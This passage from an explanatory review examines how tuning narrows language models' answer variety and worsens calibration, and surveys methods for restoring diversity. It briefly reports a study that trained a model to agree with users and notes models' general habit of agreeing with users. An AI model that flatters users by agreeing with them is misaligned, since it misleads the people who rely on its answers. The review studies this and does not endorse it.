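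The model's weights were identical in both conditions, so the model could still produce some of the missing variety, but the template suppressed it. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones in the same layout restored only a little variety. Even with the plain words "user" and "assistant", the answers were less varied than with the instruction alone.

One of the five models, a version of Tulu 3, had gone through SFT but no preference tuning. On the same story prompts, the distance between its answers rose from 0.39 with the template to 0.56 without it. SFT alone can therefore teach a model to give a narrower range of answers when the prompt contains the template's markers. If a comparison uses a template only for the tuned model, part of the gap may come from the prompt.

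Without a template, however, a tuned model may give off-task answers, which count as variety under a measure of distance. Dropping other parts of the format may not increase variety at all. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Olmo Think models answer without reasoning first, the answers became less accurate but generally no more varied.

### Supervised fine-tuning can also widen the range

A model can also be too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare models with people by asking how often two answers to the same prompt coincide. If p is the probability of each answer, this happens with probability

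C = Σ p²

If a model gives four cat names a probability of 25% each, C is 0.25. If it gives Ash 70% and the others 10% each, C is 0.52. A model is too narrow if its C is higher than people's, and over-dispersed (too varied) if its C is lower.

Training on a limited number of human answers can produce either error. Averaged over repeated training runs,

C(model) − C(people) = variance + Σ b² + 2 Σ p·b

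where p is now the share of people who give each answer and b is the model's average probability for it minus p. The variance measures how much the model's probabilities differ from run to run. Suppose people split 50:50, but one run learns 70:30 and another 30:70. The runs are right on average, so b is zero, yet each has a C of 0.58 instead of 0.50. Random error has made both models too narrow.

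The last term can be negative and outweigh the others. If people split 90:10 and every run has only reached 60:40, the three terms are 0, 0.18 and −0.48. The model's C is then 0.30 too low, so its answers are too varied.

Skobelev and colleagues compared programs written by four small instruct models with programs written by people. The two Gemma models' solutions were more alike than people's, and the two Qwen models' solutions were less alike. After supervised fine-tuning on human solutions, all four models moved closer to the human level. The team also trained the same models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every model's typical C was within 10% of people's. Training on fewer examples sometimes widened the gap, and one Qwen model's C rose to more than twice the human level on one survey before falling back.

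SFT therefore doesn't inherently tend to make a model's answers less varied than its examples, provided there are enough of them. These datasets contained many people's answers to the same question, but a developer who uses one polished answer per prompt, or answers from only a couple of models, gives the model little variety to copy.

### What raters can be blamed for

The clearest evidence that raters narrow a model's answers comes from summarising, where tuning on human comparisons made summaries of the same text more alike, with both RLHF and DPO. Even there, the effect of raters' tastes is hard to separate from the effect of the training method. To separate them, researchers would need to train models on the same pairs of summaries, with different judges choosing the winners, and compare how much variety each model lost.

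Olmo 3 shows that a model can lose just as much variety without direct human feedback. Some of its narrowness may still come from raters, because the models that wrote its training examples may themselves have been trained on human preferences, but how much is unknown. Text-davinci-002 is an intermediate case, since raters selected the examples that SFT trained it to imitate.

Raters' choices can therefore narrow a model's answers, but narrowing can also happen without them, so the variety lost in a finished chatbot doesn't measure the raters' influence. For many models, outsiders can't tell how much of the loss came from each stage. Qwen3 14B, for example, lost the most variety in Liu's comparison, but its developer has not published the version from after SFT.

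## Base and tuned models compared as predictors of people

Researchers increasingly use language models to stand in for people, for example to estimate how a population would answer a survey. Preference tuning is an odd way to prepare a model for this, because raters choose the answer they would like to receive rather than the one they would give. If a model is asked how to respond to an insulting offer for a used car, a rater will probably prefer a polite counter-offer, but many real sellers would hang up.

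A model of a population has to reproduce how often each reaction occurs, as well as which is most common. Suppose 60% of sellers hang up and 40% negotiate. A model that always predicts hanging up makes the best possible guess about any single seller, but someone who uses it to simulate 1,000 sellers will conclude that nobody negotiates. Preference tuning can make a model assign nearly all the probability to one reaction, as text-davinci-003's one-sided answers to opinion polls suggested.

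### Repeated games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well models predict what people do in games. They used 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and a tuned version from the same developer, and 10,050 decisions people had made in four kinds of repeated game.

| Game | What the person decides | Decisions | Comparisons won by base | Comparisons won by tuned |
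|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a proposed split of a sum that loses value each round | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy after a seller's message, over 20 rounds | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, reject it or trade with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Matrix games | Which of two moves to make, over 10 rounds | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| All | | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

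The matrix games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which.

For each decision, the team gave a model the rules and the game so far, then recorded the probability it gave each possible decision as the next token. They rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1 and calculated the correlation between the model's probability of "accept" (or its equivalent) and what people did, coded as 1 or 0. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 comparisons and the tuned model in 22, a ratio of 9.7 to 1.

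That ratio depends on which comparisons count. The team left out a comparison if either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid decisions, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. This removed more than half of the 480 possible comparisons. With all of them included, base models won 380 to 100, a clear but much smaller lead. The comparisons also overlap, since every model was tested on the same human decisions and 32 of the 120 pairs came from the Qwen family.

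In bargaining, base models were substantially better predictors than tuned models. The base model's correlation was typically higher than the tuned model's by 0.22 among models with under 3 billion parameters and by 0.36 among those with at least 14 billion. But no model's correlation in bargaining reached 0.5, so even the base models were not especially good predictors.

Correlation also ignores how widely a model's probabilities are spread across situations. A model that gives acceptance a probability of 51% in one situation and 49% in another can correlate with people's choices as well as one that gives 90% and 10%. The test therefore measures whether a model's probability of acceptance rises when people become more likely to accept, but not whether it matches the proportion who accept.

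The narrowing of tuned models' answers, which Shapira and colleagues connect to their result, can't fully explain it. In bargaining, the correlation between predictions and people's decisions was 0.35 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and −0.36 for the tuned version, so the tuned model tended to give higher probabilities of acceptance to offers that people refused. Narrowing pushes probabilities towards 0% or 100% but leaves their order the same, so tuning must also have changed which offers the model rated as likely to be accepted.

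### Was it the prompt?

In the main comparison, tuned models received their usual chat template and base models received plain text. Base models still won 5.0 to 1 when both got plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both got the tuned model's template. The format may therefore explain some of the wins, but most of the advantage comes from the models' weights.

A tuned model might also have been choosing its own move instead of predicting someone else's. To check this, the team varied the instructions for bargaining and negotiation, for example by asking the models to predict what a participant had decided, to act selfishly or to follow their gut feelings. Across the ten versions that gave enough usable data, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. When the instructions explicitly asked for a prediction, the tuned models still lost 105 to 3.

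### One-shot games, lotteries and first rounds

The result reversed when there was no history. One dataset covered 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, with about 93,000 decisions in total. In 57 of 71 pairs, the tuned model's predictions correlated better than the base model's with the share of people choosing each move. Tuned models predicted better in all 12 types of game. They won 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) against an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1).

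Tuned models also led in the first round of the repeated games, by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. The last two margins are small enough that they could be due to chance. From the second round on, base models led in all three games, with a margin of 82 to 4 in bargaining.

Shapira and colleagues explain this pattern as a normative bias, meaning that tuned models predict what people should do instead of what they do. Raters approve of cooperative, fair and socially appropriate behaviour. In a simple one-off problem, people behave roughly as theory recommends, so the bias does little harm and may help. Over many rounds, people bluff, retaliate and respond to each other's reputations, and the bias makes the model's predictions less accurate.

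Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Game theorists' standard recommendation is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated with it at 0.62, tuned models' predictions at 0.41 on average, and base models' at 0.28. The reversal also makes it unlikely that tuning simply damaged the models, since damaged models should do worse everywhere.

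However, "normative" here can mean either what game theory prescribes or what people approve of. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, whereas raters are supposed to reward cooperation and fairness. A shift towards the equilibrium therefore looks more like learning textbook answers than adopting raters' preferences. The study didn't measure what raters approve of, and the tuned models' training usually included supervised fine-tuning as well as preference tuning.

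A simpler possible explanation is that base models are better at picking up patterns in a person's choices. People are often consistent, so someone who has refused three offers may well refuse a fourth. A base model is trained to continue text, while a tuned model may treat each decision as a new question to answer well. This would also explain the reversal in the first round, when there is no pattern to continue. The prompt controls can't separate the two explanations, because the one version that removed the dialogue left too few usable pairs. Shapira and colleagues leave open which feature of repeated play gives base models their advantage.

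The participants played against language models or against moves that GPT-4 had produced in advance, though they didn't know this for certain. People might behave differently when they play each other.

### SimBench: when people agree and when they don't

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can predict the proportion of people who choose each answer to a multiple-choice question. It combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. The questions come from political surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas, gambles and joke ratings. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 questions about whole populations, and another has 6,343 cases about narrower groups, such as people in one age bracket.

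The score compares a model's predicted split with an even one:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

P is the split among people, Q is the model's prediction and U gives every option the same probability. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between two splits. Suppose people divide 70:30, which is 0.2 away from an even split. A prediction of 65:35 is 0.05 away and scores 75. A prediction of 90:10 scores 0, no better than an even split, although it names the right majority. A prediction of 100:0 scores −50. (In practice the team divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, since the formula breaks down when people split exactly evenly.)

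Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a tuned model, had the best score of the 45 models, at 40.80. The best base model scored 15.90, and ten models did worse than guessing an even split. The effect of tuning depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Finished instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
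| OLMo 2 32B | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.21 | – | – | 16.56 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.34 | – | – | 27.61 |

On SimBench, tuning generally improved the predictions of large models but often worsened those of small ones. The gains are consistent with the results from repeated games, because SimBench contains only single questions with no history, and Shapira and colleagues also found that tuned models predicted people better than base models on tasks of that kind.

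Hu and colleagues then sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, measured by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide evenly among the options. Across 13 pairs of models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8. Beyond that, tuning lowered the score. With two options, 0.8 is a split of about 76:24, so tuning stopped helping well before opinion was evenly divided.

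A statistical analysis separated two effects of tuning. Tuning lowered the entropy of the models' predictions, which reduced accuracy by 1.74 points on average. The other changes from tuning raised accuracy by 6.46 points, probably because the models became better at following instructions such as "answer as this group would". The net gain was 4.72 points. These estimates are reliable only if the analysis accounted for everything else that affects both entropy and accuracy.

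A more serious complication is that Hu and colleagues read base models' predictions from their token probabilities but asked tuned models to state percentages, such as 30% for option A and 70% for option B. They asked for percentages because tuned models' token probabilities gave much worse predictions, often far worse than an even split. The estimated drop of 1.74 points therefore applies to stated percentages. A researcher who simulates a survey by sampling a tuned model's answers 1,000 times relies on its token probabilities, and will probably see a much larger drop.

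Base models' advantage on divisive questions also does not necessarily mean they have learned more about people. When people split almost evenly, a model that has no information about them will be nearly right if it spreads its probability evenly. Llama 3.1 70B's score of 1.21 is about what such a model would get, and earlier tests found base models' survey answers close to random. Some of the apparent harm from tuning may therefore come from replacing an uninformed, even spread with a definite guess.

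Even the best tuned models did very badly on some subjects, often worse than guessing an even split across the answers. Two of these subjects were conspiracy beliefs and Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others. The failures on these two fit the idea of a normative bias, because people admit to attitudes that a helpful assistant has learned to avoid. But the models also failed to predict how funny people find jokes, which has little to do with norms.

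### What abstract words bring to mind

When people hear a word such as "justice", they may think of a courtroom, a feeling or a related word. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked models to list four such associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and purely verbal associations. Then they checked whether models used each category for the same words as people did.

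None of the 21 tuned models in the main test had an average correlation with people above about 0.38, while two groups of people would be expected to correlate with each other at about 0.97. A small additional test compared two base models with their tuned versions, using the same prompt for both. For Gemma 3 4B, the correlation with people was 0.411 for the base version and 0.369 for the tuned one. For Qwen3 8B, it was 0.453 for the base version and 0.359 for the tuned one. The base models mentioned internal states in 23 to 24% of their answers, the tuned versions in about 17%, and people in 32.5%.

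Chlapanis and colleagues warn that the prompt may have caused some of this. Base models needed three worked examples to follow the task, such as "sympathy" paired with "hug, friends, joy, sun". When the team chose two of the examples to emphasise one category, base models' answers shifted towards it by 6 to 8 percentage points and tuned models' by only 3 to 4. The differences in internal states are about the same size as the shift in the base models. Two larger Gemma base models couldn't follow even the longer prompt, so the comparison covers only two small models. The comparison suggests that tuning widens the gap between models and people, but that most of the gap was there before tuning.

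### Calibration: does the model know how often it is right?

For questions with a correct answer, the spread of a model's answers can show how sure it should be. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Calibration is different from predicting people, because a calibrated model may be 95% sure of a fact that only half the population knows.

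OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that RLHF barely changed how often GPT-4 answered multiple-choice exam questions correctly. The base version averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. But the training made calibration worse, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recounts.

Newer open models show the same loss. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They grouped answer options by the probability the model gave them, then averaged the gap between each group's probability and the share of its options that were correct. If a model gives 100 options a probability of 90% and 70 are correct, the gap is 20 points. In the table, the tuned models use their chat template.

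| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 24.5 |

Every tuned model was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base version. The average calibration error rose by 15.8 points, of which the chat template accounted for only 2.7. Most leading commercial models can't be compared this way because their developers don't release the base versions.

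### Why tuning makes models overconfident

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why base models are calibrated at all. Suppose a model gives its favourite answers a probability of 70% but only 60% of them are right. Treating all other answers as one, its average loss is

−0.6 · ln 0.7 − 0.4 · ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards calibration, provided it can predict how likely it is to give each answer.

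A reward for correct answers, by contrast, favours always giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and B a 40% chance. A model that gives them in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while one that always says A is right 60% of the time. Always saying A raises accuracy but makes the model look certain of an answer that is wrong in 40% of cases. Benchmarks add to the problem if they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, since a guess then can't lower the score.

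Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory by sampling 50 answers per question and grouping them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They measured a model's confidence as the share of samples that gave its most common answer. Base models of all sizes were well calibrated on mathematics and factual questions when they answered directly, while many instruct models were overconfident. In a series built on Mistral 7B, the DPO version was badly calibrated, and the base and SFT versions were better calibrated.

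This points to preference tuning as the main cause, which makes sense because SFT uses the same loss as pretraining. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also supports this explanation. It trained a tuned Qwen3 model in three ways on the same data, and SFT restored good calibration but reinforcement learning and DPO did not. However, the data included practice at judging the model's own answers, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary SFT is harmless. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) attributes overconfidence on MMLU to instruction tuning, whichever dataset the developers used.

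What a model is rewarded for may matter less. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewarded a Qwen3 model for agreeing with users. The model's calibration error rose by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The training was short, though, and a longer run might have had a larger effect.

### Asking for a percentage

If a tuned model's token probabilities are unreliable, a user can ask the model how sure it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were much better calibrated than its token probabilities. Newer results are less encouraging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models each of a question's four options separately and asked for the percentage chance that it was correct. The average error was 39 points for base models and 61 for tuned ones. A model that gave 100% to every option would have an error of 75, because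 three of the four are wrong. The test penalizes models that tend to accept any answer they are shown, so it may understate how well they judge answers they chose themselves.

Models are especially lenient towards answers that appear to be their own. Their average confidence in an answer rose by 16 to 27 points, depending on how the team asked, when the prompt presented it as the model's instead of the user's. This is the opposite of what models' habit of agreeing with users might suggest.

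Sampling the same question repeatedly also has weaknesses. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2 Chat's answers depended more on the wording of a question than the base model's did, so repeating one wording can overstate a tuned model's confidence. Step-by-step reasoning worsens calibration even in base models. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples differed from it, so the models were underconfident. Instruct models using step-by-step reasoning were also underconfident on those problems, but overconfident on harder ones.

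## Ways to widen the range without losing quality

A tuned model that answers the same way every time may have lost its other answers, or it may still have them but rarely give them. A different prompt or setting could bring out answers it still has, but recovering lost ones would require training it again. At least some of the variety survives, since Yun and colleagues doubled the distance between a tuned model's stories just by removing its chat template. Researchers have tried to widen the range at every stage from use back to pretraining, and their results give a better idea of how much variety is left.

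### Why a higher temperature disappoints

Raising the temperature makes rare tokens more likely whether they are good or bad. For example, a model might give 90% probability to its most likely next token, 1% to each of nine other good tokens, and 0.0001% to each of 10,000 bad ones.

| Temperature | Favourite token | Nine other good tokens | 10,000 bad tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
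| 1.5 | 40% | 18% | 43% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

At a temperature of 1.5, the other good tokens' share is twice what it was at 1, but the bad tokens' share is 43 times as large. At 2, even the good alternatives are less likely than they were at 1. Small risks also add up over a long answer. A model that picks a bad token 1% of the time has only a 37% chance of producing 100 tokens without one.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found distributions of this general shape in real models, with a steep drop after the first few tokens and then a long tail. Software can cut off the tail, for example by keeping only the 50 most probable tokens, but this works well only if good tokens rank above bad ones. To check, the team tried possible next tokens one at a time, let the model finish each text, and had an AI judge decide whether the result was valid. Good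 and bad tokens were mixed together far down the ranking, so any cutoff lost good tokens or let in bad ones. Larger models were only slightly better.

The team then removed the tokens the judge had rejected, but only for the first two steps of each text. The average distance in meaning between texts rose to 0.40, compared with 0.33 with the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 with no cutoff. Judging every possible token is far too slow for normal use, but the test shows that the model still had good alternatives that ordinary sampling seldom reached.

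In a simpler test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to name a random US state. When the software was given the number of valid tokens at each step and cut the ranked list of possible next tokens at exactly that number, the model could produce every state about equally often and nothing else. The model had lost none of the states, but no ordinary cutoff matched this result.

### Asking for several answers at once

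Verbalized sampling changes the request instead of the settings. The user writes "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities", followed by the task, such as telling a joke about coffee. The model writes five jokes and gives each a probability. The user can choose one, let software draw one at random, or repeat the request to get more.

A very predictable model tends to give the same joke each time a prompt asks for one, but asking for five produces some variety because the most probable reply is then a list of different jokes. *Verbalized Sampling* also argues that asking for the probability of each joke leads the model to approximate the range it learned in pretraining.

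The researchers tested this with models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes. They collected 30 answers per prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
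| Reasoning, then five with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Asking for five answers with probabilities gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking for one answer, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Asking for answers with probabilities below a threshold, such as 0.01, raised diversity further. Asking for a list without probabilities achieved 59% to 89% of the gain from asking with them. The probabilities accounted for more of the gain when people rated stories. On a four-point scale of how different two answers were, stories scored 2.74 with single requests, 2.76 with lists and 3.06 with probabilities. For jokes, the list accounted for nearly all of the gain.

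Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found that a plain list does about as well as one with probabilities. They asked Llama 8B and GPT-4o to list every answer they could think of to 92 open-ended questions, with or without probabilities. The score is the total quality of all the different answers divided by the highest possible total. With 200 answers per question, the plain list scored 26.1% for Llama and 24.8% for GPT-4o, and adding probabilities lowered this to 23.8% and 19.6%. When the team moved the instructions to the system prompt, as in the original method, probabilities helped slightly, but neither model beat its earlier plain-list score. Both models are fairly old, and *Verbalized Sampling* found larger gains in more capable ones, so probabilities may help more with those.

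Asking a model for a list of answers tends to lower their quality. Across 18 open models, Liu and colleagues found that asking for lists instead of single answers raised the number of different answers from 13.7 to 27.8 out of 50, but lowered average quality from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10. Answers also became shorter, and those further down a list tended to be worse. *Verbalized Sampling* also found some loss of quality, which was smaller in larger models and disappeared when those models reasoned before answering. Someone who wants one polished story is probably better off asking for a single story than a list.

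Asking for a list is a much better way to find out what a model can still produce than repeatedly asking for one answer. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for a travel destination gave only two different places, while a single request for a whole distribution gave 35. The stated probabilities had an entropy of about 4 bits, equivalent to about 16 equally likely destinations. The model could clearly still produce the other 33 places, but this doesn't show that its percentages match what travellers want. When a model writes a list, its earlier answers are also part of its input, so it can avoid repeating them. A varied list is therefore weaker evidence that the base model's proportions have survived.

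For simulating people, those proportions matter more than variety alone. *Verbalized Sampling* had models play people being persuaded to give to charity, and compared their donations with those in 200 real conversations. With the new prompt, the amounts were closer to the real ones, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model trained on such conversations.

### Combining a base model with a tuned one

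Software can combine the base model's variety with the tuned model's ability to follow instructions by using both to write a single answer. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) describes one such method, BACo, which chooses between the two models at every token. It uses the tuned model for punctuation, formatting and words that are easy to predict, and the base model where many words are plausible. BACo requires running two models at once, and many developers don't release their base models.

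CreativeInstruct trains a single model to do the work of both the base model and the tuned model. The team used BACo to write three answers to each of 4,000 writing prompts, put special markers around the passages that came from the base model, and trained the tuned model on these texts. When the trained model writes a new story, it inserts the markers itself and switches to a more base-like style between them.

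The team tested five models on story prompts. In the table, distance is the average difference in meaning between stories, and relevance is an AI judge's rating out of 5.

| Model | Distance, original | Distance, BACo | Distance, CreativeInstruct | Relevance, original | Relevance, CreativeInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.309 | 0.255 | 0.458 | 3.99 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.290 | 0.348 | 0.395 | 4.26 | 3.84 |
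| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.250 | 0.259 | 0.295 | 4.91 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.399 | 0.265 | 0.369 | 3.36 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.253 | – | 0.301 | 4.76 | 4.01 |

CreativeInstruct increased the distance in four of the five models and beat BACo wherever Sahu and colleagues could run both. Relevance and coherence fell in all five models, though they describe the effect on quality as minimal. A separate reward model for writing quality scored the new stories higher for four of the five.

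Three students also compared sets of five stories by the original Llama model with sets by the CreativeInstruct version, for 50 prompts. They rated the CreativeInstruct set as more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%, though the diversity result could be chance. The students agreed so little about quality that the team dropped that question, so it's unclear from this test whether the extra creativity lowered quality.

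The markers may also matter less for variety than the method's description suggests. When the team trained the Llama model on the same texts without them, the distance was 0.444, nearly as high as with them. The markers improved quality more, especially in Qwen2.5 7B, where coherence was 2.98 without them and 3.82 with them. Because the training texts include the base model's own writing, the experiment also can't show whether the tuned model recovered its earlier ways of writing or learned them again.

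Choosing among several tuned models for each question can also help. When Liu and colleagues picked the best of 18 models for each question after seeing all their answers, the score for varied, good answers was 33.0%, compared with 23.8% for the best single model. A program that had to pick a model before seeing the answers scored only 26.3%.

### Rewarding rare good answers

Preference tuning itself can also be changed so that it narrows the range less. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that ordinary training keeps a rare answer rare even when it is as good as a common one. Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), gives rare good answers a bonus. It picks a good answer that the reference model gives often, called the anchor, and sets the reward of any other good answer y to

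r(anchor) + β · log(π_ref(anchor)/π_ref(y))

Suppose Luna and Pebble are equally good names for a cat, each with a reward of 1, but the reference model gives Luna 80% of the time and Pebble 5%. Under the ordinary optimum, Luna stays 16 times as common. With β = 0.1, MARA raises Pebble's reward to

1 + 0.1 × ln 16 ≈ 1.28

The extra 0.28 multiplies Pebble's probability by exp(0.28/0.1), or about 16, which cancels Luna's lead.

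The team tested MARA on language models, in tasks with and without automatic checks, and on a model that designs molecules. They report more diversity with no loss of quality. But someone has to set the threshold for a good answer, and MARA aims to make all answers above it equally common, whether they are excellent or merely adequate. It also evens out how often each exact text appears, rather than each idea, so a joke that can be worded many ways could still crowd out one that can be worded only one way. And it can reward only answers that appear during training.

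Common answers receive more updates during training, which can make them even more common. Sinha and colleagues propose a related remedy, inverse probability scaling, which offsets the extra updates by dividing each answer's reward by how often the model gives it.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps DPO's training rule but changes the examples. DPO usually learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in a pool. The paper's method, DivPO, instead forms a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, then marks the rarest answer in the high group as preferred and the most common answer in the low group as rejected. If scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 20%, a rare answer scoring 8 can be chosen as the preferred example instead of a common one scoring 10. A looser threshold allows more variety but also more weak answers.

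The team tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. When they asked it to invent a person with a first name, birthplace and job, it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. DivPO made these details up to 30% more diverse than the original model's and up to 45.6% more diverse than those from ordinary DPO. Story diversity rose by 74.6%, with quality similar to standard methods. The result for invented people is weak evidence about other requests, because the team trained and tested the model on the same prompt. Every valid answer in that task had the same reward, so DivPO penalised Astrid only because the model chose it often.

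### Learning a whole range of answers

Reward-based methods need a rule for which answers are good. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, instead train a base model on varied sets of answers from over 90 tasks, including survey answers, poems and random numbers. Each training text starts with a description of a task, usually followed by several answers in random order. The model learns to predict only the answers, with the same loss as in pretraining. Any of the answers could come first, so the model does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible ones in the right proportions. After seeing a few answers, it can narrow its predictions.

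The team applied this to Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They drew 100 answers from each model on 22 new tasks with checkable answers and counted the different valid ones. They also measured how far the models' probabilities were from target distributions, mostly of people's answers. A distance of 0 is a perfect match. The table shows averages over the three model families.

| Version | Different valid answers, description only | With three examples added | Distance from target |
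|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 44.2 | 0.083 |
| Instruct | 11.7 | 20.7 | 0.228 |
| Spectrum Tuning, from base | 36.7 | 49.2 | 0.069 |
| Spectrum Tuning, from instruct | 33.4 | 45.2 | 0.069 |

Without examples, the base models gave few valid answers, while the instruct models gave mostly valid answers but kept repeating them. Spectrum Tuning largely avoided both problems. It worked almost as well when it started from the instruct models, so any variety they had lost in earlier tuning was easy to restore. The training tasks came from different sources than the test tasks, so the models can't simply have memorised the answers.

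These models are worse assistants than the instruct models, though. They generally scored lower on standard tests with one right answer and often ignored exact requirements, such as answering in five words. When people judged answers to ordinary chat prompts, the Gemma model gave more distinct usable answers than the base and instruct versions on one set of prompts, but on another set it did no better than the base model with a few examples in its prompt.

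Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, go back further and change pretraining. They put a short note before each document, listing such things as its topic, the kind of text and the people in it. The model therefore learns to write a note first and then a text that fits it. During supervised fine-tuning, it sees a prompt, a note and an answer, but learns to predict only the answer. In use, it writes its own note and then follows it. The aim is

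P(y|x) = ∫ R(z|x) · Q(y|x,z) dz

where x is the prompt, y the answer and z the note. R, the choice of what to write about, should stay as varied as it was after pretraining. Fine-tuning should change only Q, which determines how the model writes about it.

Models trained this way lost as little as one-sixth as much diversity as they did with ordinary fine-tuning. On stories, the method closed about 85% of the diversity gap between a tuned 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base model. However, applying it to an existing model requires more pretraining on annotated text. The results also cover only supervised fine-tuning, and later preference tuning could still narrow the model's choice of notes.

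The same study gives a reason to doubt that prompts can recover all the lost variety. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruct models generally wrote less varied ones. Asking for several stories at once, or for ideas first, made the instruct models' stories more varied, but never as varied as the base models'. The instruct models may have lost the remaining variety, or these prompts may have failed to bring it out.

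### Keeping people's disagreement

Most of these methods are designed to produce more answers but don't take into account who would want each one. Ordinary preference tuning also discards that information, because a reward model gives each answer a single score that doesn't show which raters liked it. The PRISM study found that even the most popular model is far from everyone's favourite.

For many of their tasks, Sorensen and colleagues put each person's answers together in a single training text. Before the model sees any of these answers, it has to allow for everyone who might be answering, but after several it can adjust to that person. Disagreement between people then helps the model learn how tastes and opinions go together, instead of averaging out.

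The gains so far are mainly in calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, Gemma predicted individual people's answers correctly 42.6% of the time after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 42.1% for the base version and 40.4% for the instruct version. But the gap between its confidence and accuracy was only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the base version and 22.3 for the instruct version. A well-calibrated assistant could act on a user's likely preference when its confidence is high and ask the user when it is low.

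A chatbot that has learned the spread of opinion still needs a way to decide what to say to someone whose views it doesn't know. It could describe the main positions, ask a question, or pick one view at random, though picking at random would usually be a bad idea.

### Where variety does harm

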